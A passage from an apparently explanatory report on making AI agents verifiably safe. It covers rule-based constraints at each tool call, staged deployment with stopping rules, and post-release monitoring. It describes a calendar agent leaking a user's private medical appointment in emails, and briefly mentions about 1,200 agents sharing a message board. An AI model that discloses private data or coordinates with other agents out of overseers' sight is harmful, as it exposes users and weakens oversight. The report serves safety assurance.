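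*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and gives the reason in its email to colleagues, even though every tool has worked as intended.

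The analysis starts with the people affected, including those who never use the agent. For each, the analyst lists what they value and turns it into a possible loss, so the user's privacy becomes "private information leaks". The analyst then works out which behaviour could cause the loss, writes a requirement against it, and translates this into rules that software can enforce at each tool call. Doshi and colleagues sort these rules into four groups:

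- Block: private event details may not go into an email to someone who isn't attending.
- Require: after every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee.
- Allow: the first such email needs no approval from the user.
- Confirm: the user must approve any private information in an email.

For the refund agent, a blocking rule would keep one customer's order details out of messages to another, and a requirement would make the agent record every payment on the account. The requirement covers cases where the agent stops halfway through a refund.

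Doshi and colleagues used software to search every sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a mathematical model of the calendar agent. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. The researchers had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules in a working agent.

The guarantee also depends on reliable data labels. If the medical appointment is labelled public, the blocking rule will not stop it from being shared. Labels are easier to trust for a company's own tools than for tools from an open market. The analyst also still has to think of the possible loss. Listing outsiders among the people affected might have led AISI to ask what its agents could do to them, but the method does not guarantee that. Doshi and colleagues consider general-purpose agents especially difficult because nobody can state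 precise requirements for such a wide range of tasks.

Failure rates are still needed alongside constraints. The retailer can forbid disclosures by rule, but it has to count ordinary refund errors. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risks.

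### Gradual exposure with stopping rules

A company can also gather the missing evidence from real use, in stages small enough to limit the harm. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep reassessing them. TechInformed adds that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

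Each stage needs a rule for stopping. For example, the retailer might let a new version of the refund agent handle 100,000 conversations, but withdraw it at the fourth disclosure.

| True disclosure rate of the new version | Chance that it passes the stage |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the limit) | 98% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 65% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 1% |

The rule catches a version that is ten times too dangerous, but one that is three times too dangerous will probably pass. The retailer can get the same chances of detection from only 25,000 conversations if it counts how often the agent wrongly opens a customer record, which is four times as common as a disclosure. This works only if the new version still discloses something in about a quarter of those cases.

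The retailer must also decide beforehand what happens after a stop. If it makes a cosmetic change to the prompt and restarts the count, a version with three times the permitted failure rate has an 88% chance of passing at least one of two attempts. The count should therefore carry over unless engineers have found and removed the cause. Under the October practices for testing agents, operators should check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before a restart, and resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

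Gradual exposure depends on somebody noticing the failures, and disclosures could easily go unnoticed unless the retailer checks its logs. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release. Gradual exposure also depends on a small trial resembling full use. Fraudsters may wait until the retailer raises the payment limits, and a trial with one agent could not have revealed the message board that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared. A stopping rule also allows some harm before it is triggered. The retailer can tolerate a few disclosures in a trial, but one bulk failure might ruin the business, so the limits on bulk failures have to work from the first conversation.
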